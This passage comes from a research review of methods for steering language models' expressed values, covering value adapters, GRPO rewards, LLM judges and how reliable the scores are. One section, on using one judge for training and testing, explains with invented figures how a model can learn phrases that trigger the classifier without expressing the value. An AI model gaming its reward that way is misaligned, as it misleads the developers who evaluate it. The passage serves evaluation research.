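Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the first three measures. On Llama, Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks their eight conditions in the same order as rank correlation, from 0.176 for the base model to 0.126 for adapters with a prompt, so the order holds even when the measure accounts for the gaps between values. Their top-3 overlap scores need to be compared with a baseline. The best method reaches 0.637, but the base model, which is given no information about the person, already reaches 0.53. Scores for matching the single highest value vary more, from 0.224 to 0.412.

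All three scores cover only the values relevant to the scenario. The scores do not drop when an answer starts to express an irrelevant value, so developers have to check for such changes separately.

### Measuring strength by ranking

These graded measures need a judge that can rate how strongly an answer expresses a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) found that language models give unstable ratings when asked directly for a number. The researchers sampled 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, had several language models score them from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it), and compared the results with scores derived from rankings.

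| Test | Direct ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the highest and lowest model's score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Rate at which models disagree about support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

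Their explanation is that models use the scale differently but largely agree on which of two texts supports a value more. They use that agreement to build a scale in four steps:

1. For each of 32 values, rights and duties, they collect up to 10,000 short texts from existing datasets.
2. Five language models compare pairs of these texts and choose the one that supports the value more strongly.
3. A statistical model gives each text i a strength θᵢ, such that the probability of choosing text i over text j is e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). The fitted strengths are those that make the observed choices most probable.
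4. They rescale the strengths to run from −10 to 10. Seven language models look for implausible scores, and people review any text that at least two of them flag.

To score a new answer, another language model, Gemma-3-27B, ranks it three times, each time among five different texts from the database that cover the scale. The same formula extends to these longer rankings if each is treated as a series of choices, first the strongest of six texts, then the strongest of the remaining five, and so on. The database scores stay fixed, so the only unknown is the strength of the new answer. If the five texts have scores of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the answer always comes second, its most probable strength before a final calibration is 6, halfway between its two neighbours.

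An answer that outranks every text gets the score of the highest-ranked text, so the method cannot distinguish between very strong answers. A more important limit for combined targets is that each value has its own scale, so an answer that scores 6 for both security and tradition does not necessarily express both equally strongly. The scores can show whether steering has increased each value, but they do not directly show which value has priority in an answer.

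Kim and colleagues checked the scale with 25 human evaluators. The database scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings from four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2. When people chose the stronger of two texts, their choice matched the database 85.3% of the time. The disagreements mostly involved texts with similar scores, as one would expect of a sound scale. The main uncertainty is how well these results apply to longer answers, because the database consists largely of short statements.

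### Asymmetric steering and combined values

Kim and colleagues used this scale to measure how far ten models could be steered. Six were open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four were commercial. The researchers steered mainly by prompt, telling the model that it was a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. On Qwen3-32B, they also tried adding activation directions and using a small trained module that fed the value into the model, but both had a limited effect. They did not test LoRA adapters, so their results may not hold for adapters.

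The steering gain is the steered answer's score minus the default answer's score. It was often larger in one direction than in the other. Hedonism rose when the prompt asked for more of it, but was hard to lower when the prompt asked for less. Security mostly moved downwards, because the default answers already expressed it strongly and left little room for an increase. A small gain can therefore mean that the model was already close to the target, so a report should give the starting score as well as the gain.

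Conformity hardly moved in either direction, but this seems to depend partly on the prompt's wording. In one test, a prompt to reject conformity still produced an average score of 4.7, which is well on the supportive side. When the prompt instead rejected two narrower parts of conformity, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, the score fell to −1.7. A value that looks hard to steer may just be poorly described in the prompt.

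The effect of prompting also differed between models. When the prompt strongly rejected benevolence and universalism, Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 still stayed close to their default on these values, while Grok-4 and Gemma-3 moved far from theirs. Models with similar scores can behave differently. In one example, the prompt described a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them as a value, and asked whether to give money to charity or buy a luxury. Claude declined to play the role, whereas Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. Both responses score as weak steering, so refusals need to be counted separately.

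When the prompt combined two similar values, their effects roughly added up. Asking for a lot of one and a little of the other moved the scores in about the requested proportion. Opposed values led to trade-offs. For example, when the prompt strongly rejected both conformity and hedonism, the score for one fell sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly.

When a prompt set five values at different strengths, the one it strongly supported dominated the answer. Requests to reject a value usually weakened it without reversing it. A strong request for universalism could also reduce conformity even when the prompt asked for slightly more of it. These patterns broadly fit Schwartz's circle, but a score averaged over all five values would hide them.

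### How well judges agree with people

The judge in V-RoLoRA is a small classifier based on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with one version for each vocabulary. Wang and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 72.18% on ValueEval and 78.03% on the Moral Integrity Corpus. If false positives and misses are about equally common, then on ValueEval roughly 28 of every 100 values the judge reports are wrong, and it misses about the same share of the values that people labelled. Micro-F1 is a poor measure of how well the judge recognises rare values, for the same reason that it is a poor measure of how well a model expresses them.

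These figures also give a benchmark for controllability scores. The human-written answers in ValueEval match their targets by definition, since the targets come from their labels, yet the classifier would give them a micro-F1 of about 0.72. V-RoLoRA's best score on ValueEval, 0.55, is therefore closer to human performance on this test than it appears. A model that scored well above 0.72 would fit the classifier better than the human answers do, which would be a warning sign.

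Large language models can judge values without special training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give GPT-4o-mini definitions of all 19 values and instruct it to ignore mentions of a value's name and rate only the advice and the reasons. To check its ratings, they asked 51 people to rate how strongly each answer emphasised six values, three relevant to the scenario and three irrelevant. Half of the answers came from the base model and half from prompting with selected values.

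The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.48, so one set of ratings accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. This agreement is only moderate, but people also disagree with one another about the values in a text, and noise in individual ratings lowers the correlation. Having several people rate each answer would show how much of the disagreement comes from the human raters.

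| Values | Human rating, base model | Human rating, prompted | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

People saw the effect of steering only in the targeted values, whose ratings rose by 0.19 on a six-point scale. This increase is small, about a sixth of the difference people already saw between targeted and irrelevant values in the base model's answers. In the automatic evaluation, the same change of method raised the rank correlation from 0.131 to 0.372. The two results do not contradict each other, because they measure different things, but a reader who sees only the correlation could easily expect a more noticeable change in the answers.

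Poole and Jahanbakhsh left answers from adapters out of the human test because fine-tuning also changes style, which might influence people's ratings. They argue that prompting steers least, so agreement on prompted answers sets a minimum for the stronger methods. That would follow if stronger steering only made the values easier to recognise. But if an adapter also teaches a style that GPT-4o-mini associates with a value, GPT-4o-mini's scores could become less accurate as they rise.

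A judge's error can depend on the method it is scoring. In their check of logical quality, 52 people and GPT-4o scored the same answers from 1 to 5. People's scores were higher than GPT-4o's by 0.13 points for the base model, 0.16 for prompting and 0.47 for adapters with a prompt. A test of only the base model and prompting would have missed most of this difference. Only human value ratings of adapter answers can show whether the value rater has a similar problem. Agreement on logical quality was also low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.21 between GPT-4o and people and 0.10 among people.

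### Using one judge for training and testing

V-RoLoRA uses the same classifier to reward answers during training and to score them afterwards. Random mistakes in the reward tend to average out over many answers, but the model can learn to repeat whatever causes systematic ones.

Suppose the classifier labels an answer as expressing security whenever it contains a phrase such as "long-term stability", even if its argument has nothing to do with security. GRPO then gives that answer the same reward as one that really argues from security. If the phrase is easier to produce than the argument, training may mostly make the phrase more common. The numbers in the table are invented.

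| Share of answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Argue from security | 40% | 45% |
| Only use a phrase that triggers the classifier | 10% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 5% |
| Share the classifier counts as expressing security | 50% | 95% |

The classifier's score rises by 45 percentage points, while the real improvement is 5 points. A judge that makes different mistakes would reveal the problem, but new test questions would not, because the phrase raises the classifier's score on them too.

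Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may be biased in ways that affect both the training and the results. They found similar gains when they built it on a different small model, Llama-3.2-1B. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on the quirks of one model, but a classifier trained on the same labels can still learn the same mistakes. Their human comparisons are a better safeguard because they do not use the classifier.

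The main results may also favor V-RoLoRA, because it is the only method trained against the classifier that scores all the methods. When the other methods were also trained with the same reward, all of them improved. That comparison is fairer, but the classifier could still have inflated every score.

A judge can influence the result even when its scores aren't used as a reward, because developers often try several settings and keep the one that scores best. If eight settings are equally good and the judge's average for each has a random error of 0.02, the winner will look about 0.03 better than it is. Testing the winner on new questions removes this overestimate. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used one set of scenarios to choose the strength of activation steering and another for the final test. But the same raters scored both sets, so any systematic preference they had still affected the final scores.

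Their adapters are linked to the judge less directly. GPT models produced and labelled the training data, and another GPT model scored the results. The adapters may partly have learned how GPT models express a value, which a GPT rater would probably recognise more easily than a person would. Replacing the rater with a model from another company would be a simple first test of this.

### A minimum set of results

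A report on value steering should include at least the following:

- Scores for the unsteered model on the same questions and targets, with several answers to each question if the model samples its answers at random.
- Scores for a strong prompt on the same base model. The prompt should define the values, select those relevant to the question and say which ones matter less, because almost any adapter can beat a poor prompt.
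- Scores from an independent judge that had no part in training, choosing settings or selecting targets. Its accuracy should be given for each value, on answers similar to those in the test.
- Human ratings of a random sample that includes adapter answers. The raters should not know which method wrote an answer, and several should rate each one.
- Results for each value and each common combination, with the number of answers behind them. The margins of error should allow for repeated use of the same questions and profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do this with a statistical model, since their answers reuse the same profiles and scenarios many times.
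- The change in values that nobody asked to change, including those irrelevant to the question.

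## How much control has been achieved over combined values

The most direct evidence on control over several values at once comes from the V-RoLoRA experiments. Wang and colleagues trained the system in four settings, pairing each of two models (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) with each of two value sets (the ten Schwartz values in ValueEval and the six foundations in the Moral Integrity Corpus). They compared it with seven other adapter methods. For plain LoRA and CoLA, the prompt states the target in words and defines each requested value. The other five (HydraLoRA, MTL-LoRA, MALoRA, FlyLoRA and MOELoRA) were designed to train one model on several tasks, and they receive the target as a row of digits, as V-RoLoRA does.

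### Gains over plain LoRA

On Qwen and ValueEval, micro-F1 is 0.472 for plain LoRA and 0.548 for V-RoLoRA. If false positives and misses are about equally common, V-RoLoRA's answers express about 55 of every 100 requested values, compared with 47 for plain LoRA. On the same assumption, about 45 of every 100 values that the classifier finds in V-RoLoRA's answers were not requested.

Mean Jaccard similarity rises from 0.336 to 0.400, so on average two-fifths of the values found in either the request or the answer are in both. Suppose a user asks for security, universalism and benevolence, and the answer expresses security, universalism, achievement and power. Two of the five values match, so the score is 0.40. But a model that matched four targets in ten perfectly and missed the other six completely would have the same average. Some mismatches are also the classifier's mistakes, since even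 human-written answers would reach a micro-F1 of only about 0.72.

### The claim of best overall control

Wang and colleagues claim that V-RoLoRA has the highest overall controllability on micro-F1, macro-F1 and Jaccard. The table compares it with the best of the seven other methods on each measure.

| Model and dataset | Micro-F1 | Best other | Macro-F1 | Best other | Jaccard | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
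| Qwen, ValueEval | 0.548 | 0.508 | 0.445 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.365 |
| Qwen, Moral Integrity Corpus | 0.445 | 0.467 | 0.370 | 0.434 | 0.348 | 0.355 |
| Llama, ValueEval | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.334 | 0.454 | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| Llama, Moral Integrity Corpus | 0.481 | 0.436 | 0.352 | 0.414 | 0.386 | 0.322 |

V-RoLoRA has the best micro-F1 and Jaccard scores in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Qwen on the Moral Integrity Corpus, FlyLoRA beats it on those two measures and on macro-F1. V-RoLoRA never has the best macro-F1, and in three settings it has the lowest of all eight methods. With Llama on ValueEval, its macro-F1 is 0.334, compared with 0.406 for plain LoRA. Macro-F1 gives rare values the same weight as common ones, so users who ask for less common values may do better with plain LoRA.

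It is unclear how reliable the smaller differences are. Wang and colleagues mark several results as statistically significant, including a lead of only 0.008 in micro-F1 on Llama and ValueEval, but they do not say whether their test compares repeated training runs or individual answers. When they compare V-RoLoRA with altered versions of itself, they mark its score of 0.4446 as significantly better than the strongest alternative's 0.4443. LoRA and CoLA also have identical scores to four decimal places on all three measures for Llama and the Moral Integrity Corpus, which is unlikely for two separately trained models that sample their answers at random.

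### What the router and the reward contribute

V-RoLoRA adds a pool of experts, a router (the "gate") and a reward stage to plain LoRA. Wang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The table gives their results on ValueEval, with plain LoRA for comparison.

| Version | Micro-F1, Qwen | Macro-F1, Qwen | Jaccard, Qwen | Micro-F1, Llama | Macro-F1, Llama | Jaccard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
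| Full V-RoLoRA | 0.548 | 0.445 | 0.400 | 0.529 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| Without GRPO | 0.503 | 0.434 | 0.361 | 0.504 | 0.439 | 0.359 |
| Without the gate | 0.481 | 0.400 | 0.335 | 0.482 | 0.404 | 0.343 |
| One adapter instead of a pool | 0.523 | 0.447 | 0.391 | 0.524 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Plain LoRA | 0.472 | 0.403 | 0.336 | 0.478 | 0.406 | 0.342 |

The figures without GRPO match those of MOELoRA in all twelve comparisons across the two models and datasets. Either the two designs are effectively the same before the reward stage, or Wang and colleagues reused one set of results for both. In both cases, the tables show no gain from the new router before GRPO.

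Removing the gate lowers Jaccard by 0.065 on Qwen and 0.046 on Llama, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the router is the main source of control. But in all twelve comparisons, the version without a gate scores within 0.009 of plain LoRA, which had no reward stage. In a separate test, the reward improved all the other methods, and plain LoRA improved the most. The version without a gate should therefore have scored clearly higher than plain LoRA if it had been through the reward stage. It may have skipped that stage, in which case the drop reflects the loss of both the gate and the reward.

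Replacing the pool with one adapter makes much less difference. On ValueEval, the single adapter keeps 86% of V-RoLoRA's gain in Jaccard over plain LoRA with Qwen and 90% with Llama. Softmax over a single expert always gives a weight of 1, so the router's output cannot depend on the target. The target presumably reaches the model through the prompt. If so, most of the improvement on ValueEval comes from applying the reward to an ordinary adapter. With Llama, the single adapter also avoids most of the loss in macro-F1. The pool seems more useful on the Moral Integrity Corpus with Llama, where the single adapter keeps only half of the gain. With Qwen on the same corpus, the single adapter has a slightly higher Jaccard than the full system.

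Freezing the random matrix also has a surprisingly large effect. When Wang and colleagues made it trainable, micro-F1 on Qwen fell from 0.548 to 0.509 on ValueEval and from 0.445 to 0.420 on the Moral Integrity Corpus, which is about the level of MOELoRA without the reward. Llama's score also fell on the Moral Integrity Corpus but rose slightly on ValueEval. A trainable matrix can represent every mixture that a frozen one can, so the difference must come from how training proceeds or from chance. Repeating the training with several random matrices would show whether it was chance.

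### Comparisons with MODPO and GSPO

Wang and colleagues also compared their system with MOELoRA trained by two other methods, MODPO and GSPO. MODPO extends DPO to several objectives. GSPO is a close relative of GRPO that bases its updates on the probability of the whole answer rather than of each token. The table gives mean Jaccard for Qwen.

| Method | ValueEval | Moral Integrity Corpus |
|---|---|---|
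| MOELoRA, no further training | 0.361 | 0.307 |
| MOELoRA with MODPO | 0.258 | 0.259 |
| MOELoRA with GSPO | 0.347 | 0.309 |
| V-RoLoRA | 0.400 | 0.348 |

V-RoLoRA performs much better than the other methods, but the comparison is weak. MODPO made MOELoRA much worse and GSPO barely changed it, so both may have had poor settings. V-RoLoRA also uses a different router, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to GRPO.

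Wang and colleagues suggest that MODPO fails because it compresses several values into one margin between two answers, which produces conflicting gradients. A simpler cause may be how they built the training pairs. In each pair, they chose an answer written for the target combination of values and rejected one written for a different combination. If the target is security and universalism and the other combination is security and achievement, both answers should express security, so the pair gives the model little training in expressing it.

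### Human preferences

Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology or related fields compared V-RoLoRA's answers with those of the other methods, and the majority vote decided each comparison. The annotators saw the target values and two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the answer that better matched the values.

| Compared with | V-RoLoRA better | Tie | Other method better |
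|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA and CoLA | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| MALoRA | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| MTL-LoRA | 48% | 14% | 38% |
| FlyLoRA | 48% | 13% | 39% |
| HydraLoRA | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| MOELoRA | 38% | 32% | 30% |

The annotators preferred V-RoLoRA's answers to plain LoRA's by a large margin. The comparison with MOELoRA is more informative about the reward stage, because MOELoRA scores the same as V-RoLoRA does when GRPO is removed. In 62% of those comparisons, the annotators judged MOELoRA's answer to be at least as good as V-RoLoRA's.

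Wang and colleagues give two sample sizes, 100 items per dataset in the main text and 200 in an appendix. If annotators had no preference between V-RoLoRA and MOELoRA, a gap as large as 38% to 30% would arise by chance about 20% of the time with 200 comparisons in total, and about 6% with 400. The result for plain LoRA would be convincing at either size.

These percentages also do not measure how often an answer expresses the whole target. In one example from the questionnaire, the question is whether schools should abandon uniforms, and the target is security and universalism. The first answer favours abandoning them because they can be a financial burden for some parents, which is closer to universalism. The second favours keeping them because they promote unity and a shared identity, which is closer to security. An annotator could reasonably prefer either answer, though neither clearly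 expresses both values.

### Collapse onto common combinations

On both datasets, answers collapse onto a few common combinations, but this is hard to see in the ValueEval scores because the common targets there are very similar. Of the 20 that Wang and colleagues list, 18 include security or universalism, eight include both, and none includes stimulation or tradition. These counts are the same whether the ten digits in each target follow the order of the paper's list of values or alphabetical order.

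A model could therefore get a good score while ignoring its target. If every answer expressed only security and universalism, and the classifier recognised this correctly, the mean Jaccard over these 20 targets would be 0.44, counting each target equally. V-RoLoRA's 0.40 is not directly comparable, because the full test includes rarer targets and the classifier makes mistakes. Still, measuring the effect of steering requires a comparison with a model that receives no target. Wang and colleagues include neither that nor the base model without an adapter, so it is unclear how much of the 0.40 comes from steering.

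The reward stage raises micro-F1 and Jaccard in all four settings but lowers macro-F1 in three. This could be because the model learns to express common values more often, whatever the target. The human comparisons can't rule this out. When most targets include security or universalism, annotators will often prefer an answer that expresses these values, even if the model would have given it for any target. Scoring the answers against shuffled targets would show whether the model is following the target or just expressing common values.

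Scores also depend on how many values are requested. On ValueEval, the answers tend to express only one or two values, fewer than most targets request. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, they usually express one. If an answer expresses two values and both are correct, its Jaccard score is 0.67 when the user requests three values, 0.50 for four and 0.29 for seven. The answers probably express so few values partly because of their format. A typical ValueEval answer is one sentence that gives a stance and a single reason, which leaves little room for a third value.

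### Combinations missing from training

Wang and colleagues held the rarest 10% of combinations out of training, and the test on these combinations shows most clearly whether the router learns what each digit means.

| Method | Jaccard, ValueEval | Jaccard, Moral Integrity Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| V-RoLoRA | 0.327 | 0.307 |

Prompting did better on both datasets, probably because a prompt describes values in words the base model has already learned, so a new combination consists of familiar parts. The digits have no meaning to the model until training connects them with answers.

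V-RoLoRA scored lower on rare combinations than on the ordinary tests with either base model. This seems to be due more to V-RoLoRA's limited ability to generalise than to the difficulty of the combinations, because prompting scored higher on them than plain LoRA did on the ordinary tests, and plain LoRA also receives its target through the prompt. This conclusion is tentative, because Wang and colleagues do not name the base model or explain whether "prompt-based" means an untrained model with instructions or an adapter trained with prompts.

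They describe the advantage of prompting as slight and argue that V-RoLoRA is more reliable on ordinary targets, which they say cover most practical cases. But prompting's lead of 0.047 on ValueEval is larger than V-RoLoRA's lead of 0.035 over the best other method on the ordinary Qwen test. The ordinary targets also fit arguments in the dataset, whereas users may want quite different combinations. A developer who expects unusual requests should test prompting first, or use it as a fallback for combinations that are rare in the training data.

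### Testing the explanation

Wang and colleagues blame the collapse on the classifier's unbalanced training data. This explanation is plausible and fits the fall in macro-F1, but they did not test it.

Other causes would produce a similar pattern. The example answers used for SFT have the same imbalance as the classifier's training data. The reward gives credit for leaving values out, which also favours answers with few values. The router may send most targets to the same experts. Or the answers may be more varied than they appear, if the classifier reports common combinations even when an answer expresses rare ones. Several experiments would help to separate these causes:

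- Run the classifier on the human-written answers in the test set. If it reports the same few combinations for them, at least part of the collapse is a measurement error.
- Examine the model's answers after SFT and before GRPO. If they already collapse, the reward is not the original cause.
- Train a second classifier on a balanced set of combinations and repeat GRPO with no other change. A different judge, preferably a person, should score both models.
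- Keep the original classifier but use Jaccard similarity as the reward.
- Record the router's weights for each target. If they hardly differ, a reward for balanced use of the experts may help, such as the one Ma and colleagues tested on mathematical reasoning.

Reinforcement learning itself might also be responsible, since it pushes a model toward whatever scores highest. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* provides some evidence against this. It compared reward-maximising methods with one that tries to preserve a spread of good answers, using two model families on two kinds of moral-reasoning task, and the reward-maximising methods did as well or better. But those tasks scored the quality of moral reasoning against a rubric, so they did not require a model to express different values on request.

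### Values said to resist fine-tuning

Some values might be so firmly established in a model that no adapter could change them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, make a claim of this kind. They sort the ten Schwartz values by the cheapest intervention that changes them enough, in four levels:

1. a prompt
2. chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering
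3. fine-tuning with SFT or DPO
4. continued pre-training on a large collection of texts

One paper describes values at the fourth level as "completely immune to partial fine-tuning". If tradition were immune, for example, no adapter could satisfy a request for both tradition and security.

Zhang and colleagues ran SFT and DPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across the 20 combinations of ten values and two models, only tradition on Qwen reached the fourth level. The table shows how much each method changed a value's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

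| Value and model | Prompt | Chain-of-thought | SFT | DPO | Assigned level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition, Qwen | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.093 | Pre-training |
| Tradition, Llama | 0.203 | 0.323 | 0.551 | 0.358 | Fine-tuning |
| Power, Qwen | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.835 | 0.335 | Fine-tuning |
| Power, Llama | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.495 | Fine-tuning |
| Stimulation, Qwen | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.625 | Fine-tuning |

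SFT did change Qwen's Tradition score, by 0.227, but this was below the threshold that Zhang and colleagues set for an effective intervention. They assign a value to pre-training by default when every less intensive method falls short. They report no results from continued pre-training, so they are assuming that it can succeed where SFT fell short.

The classification also depends on an unstated threshold. The assigned levels imply that it lies between 0.240 and 0.263 in the main results, because a prompt that changed a value by 0.240 was classed as insufficient and one that changed a value by 0.263 was classed as sufficient. In the validation on a second dataset, the levels imply a threshold between 0.197 and 0.215. With that lower threshold, SFT's change of 0.227 would count as effective, and no value in either model would require pre-training.

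The validation does not independently confirm the result for tradition either. It includes no SFT results, and its DPO figures are identical to those in the main results. Zhang and colleagues report a 100% match rate for the fourth level, but this rate covers a single case, in which the method with the largest effect was not retested.

The evidence that other values need fine-tuning is also mixed. The main results recommend fine-tuning in four cases because it changed the values much more, but a prompt or chain-of-thought had already passed the threshold in all four. On the second dataset, a prompt alone was enough for power and stimulation in both models. The paper's text even uses power on Qwen as an example of a value that needs only a prompt, which raised its score from 0.44 to 0.85. The large effect of fine-tuning on power is notable because Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that profiles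 putting power first were among the hardest to match.

The table gives only absolute changes, so it does not show whether a value moved toward the target or away from it. Zhang and colleagues also do not say how much training data they used or whether they trained adapters or all the weights, and they measured each value separately, not in combination. Testing for real resistance would require training adapters of several ranks on increasing amounts of data about tradition. The score would have to stop rising before it reached the target, and continued pre-training would then have to raise it further.

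## Whether the steering holds in new situations and longer conversations

Most evidence on control so far comes from single answers to questions much like those in the training data. Real use differs from these tests in at least four ways, and a method can handle one difference but fail on another.

| Test | What changes | Tested with value adapters? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The phrasing of the question or its answer options | Partly, with new value statements in familiar survey questions |
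| New task | The kind of problem the model has to deal with | Yes, with adapters for single values |
| Opposition | A prompt or a user argues for a conflicting value | Only indirectly |
| Many turns | The conversation goes on after the first answer | No test found |

### New wording

Early evidence on whether models answer consistently when a question is reworded was fairly encouraging. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used about 8,000 questions on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights to compare a model's answers to several paraphrases of the same question. Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. Chat models were less consistent than the same models before chat training, mostly on controversial topics. This could mean that fine-tuning makes a model's values less stable. But the measure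 compares answer probabilities, so a model that always splits its probability evenly between "yes" and "no" counts as perfectly consistent.

Models of the size used in most work on value adapters did worse in a later test. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models rated how similar they were to the people in 40 short portraits, on a six-point scale, and chose between two actions in 1,613 scenarios where values conflict. Du and colleagues asked each question ten times, then repeated the test with paraphrases, spelling mistakes and rearranged answer options. They also asked for free-text answers.

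| Model | Portraits with varying ratings | Scenarios with varying choices | Same stance in free text, portraits | Same stance in free text, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% | 41.8% |

The first two columns give the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once in ten identical attempts. Repeating one prompt is a poor test of stability. Mistral-7B gave every portrait the same rating all ten times, but after small changes to the prompt, its ratings matched the original ones only 20.5% of the time. Picking one of the six ratings at random would match about 17% of the time. Its stance in free text was the same across all ten attempts for only 10% of the portraits.

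Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever option came second. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the two options, it kept its original choice of action in only 36% of cases. Moore and colleagues found no such bias in a Llama 3 model of the same size, but they measured the probabilities of the options, whereas Du and colleagues had the model write out an answer to a longer prompt. The models' own confidence ratings had little correlation with the stability of their answers.

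None of these models had a value adapter. An adapter might make answers more stable by pushing them all in one direction, or it might work only with the kind of prompt used in training. A developer can check by paraphrasing each test question several times and comparing the effect of the paraphrasing with that of the adapter. If rewording a question changes the expressed values as much as adding the adapter does, users will not notice much steering.

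### From survey ratings to moral verdicts

The fullest test of adapters on a new kind of task comes from Nie and colleagues. They trained adapters to give low ratings to statements about a value, then checked whether this changed the models' judgements of real conflicts between people. The models were Falcon3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, the training had four steps:

1. Combine 594 first-person statements about the ten Schwartz values with several survey templates, which gives about 16,000 questions. A typical template asks how much the statement motivates the model's actions, from 1 to 6.
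2. Record the model's usual rating of every statement.
3. For one target value, replace the usual ratings with 1. Keep the usual ratings for the other nine values.
4. Train one LoRA adapter on these questions and ratings with SFT, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other values.

Nie and colleagues also trained a control adapter on the same questions with every rating left at its usual level. Comparing an adapter with this control removes any effect of learning to answer surveys.

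On statements kept out of training, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points on Falcon, 2.39 on Llama and 2.57 on Qwen, out of a possible 5. Ratings for the other values changed by only 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points. Average scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and on GSM8K fell by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points.

The results for hedonism were weak, with falls of 0.00, 0.58 and 0.30 points, but the number of test examples suggests that only two hedonism statements were held out. The survey test also only partly shows whether the steering holds with new wording. The statements were new, but the templates came from the same family as in training, and a majority vote over several templates hid any differences between them.

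For the new task, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts that people with a high and a low commitment to that value would probably give. In one post, someone who recently got out of debt refuses a close friend a large loan. The label for this post was security, with the prediction that people who care a lot about security would say the writer was not in the wrong and people who care little about it would say the opposite. Two people checked 290 of these labels for reasonableness and gave the choice of value an average score of 4.1 out of 5 and the direction of the verdicts 4.4.

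The model does not write a verdict in this test. Nie and colleagues compute the probability of each of three labels (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral) and combine the changes into one number:

gain = Σ wᵢ (pᵢ with the adapter − pᵢ with the control)

The weight w is 1 for the verdict expected from low commitment, −1 for the verdict expected from high commitment, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. The table applies these weights to the loan example, using invented probabilities.

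| Verdict | Weight | Control | Adapter that lowers security | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wrong | 1 | 30% | 36% | +6% |
| Not in the wrong | −1 | 60% | 52% | +8% |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 10% | 12% | +1% |

The gain is 15%, but the most probable verdict is still "not in the wrong". The shift is also smaller than it looks, because probability that moves from one side to the other counts twice, making the largest possible gain 200%.

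The table below gives the measured gains. It leaves out stimulation, hedonism and tradition, which have only 13, 20 and 31 posts.

| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.51% | 25.62% | 8.72% |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.66% | 19.21% | 39.58% |
| Power | 243 | −0.87% | 7.43% | 5.35% |
| Security | 500 | 10.64% | 12.35% | 60.66% |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.58% | −2.39% | −3.04% |
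| Benevolence | 500 | 3.48% | 9.04% | 13.98% |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.62% | 8.17% | 14.55% |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.08% | 10.58% | 18.50% |

Five of the seven values shifted verdicts in the expected direction on all three models, which is good evidence that training on survey digits can affect a different task. But the effect is modest. Qwen's average of 18.50% equals moving about 9 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite, and more than half of that average comes from security. Without security, Qwen would average 9.5% and Llama 10.2%, so Qwen's apparent lead depends on a single value.

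Other methods had almost no effect with the same statements. DPO's best average was 1.13%, on Falcon, and activation steering's was 1.18%, on Qwen. On Llama, DPO moved verdicts the wrong way by 3.59%. These results don't show that DPO trains value adapters poorly in general, because its training pairs here were bare statements for and against a value, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained on full pieces of advice and tested on advice. The survey and verdict tasks also both ask for a very short answer from a fixed list, which may favour SFT on digits. Nie and colleagues did not test free-form advice or dialogue, which they name as future work.

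The main experiments only lowered values, but people will often want answers that express a value more strongly. When Nie and colleagues trained adapters with target ratings of 6 instead of 1, the average shift in the intended direction was 0.61% on Falcon, 3.61% on Llama and 2.11% on Qwen. On Qwen, verdicts moved in the intended direction by 11.89% for self-direction and 14.19% for achievement, but moved slightly in the wrong direction for security and universalism. Nie and colleagues note that the models already rated most values highly, leaving little room for an increase. Kim and colleagues found the same ceiling for security when they steered with prompts.

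### Conformity and the gap between ratings and choices

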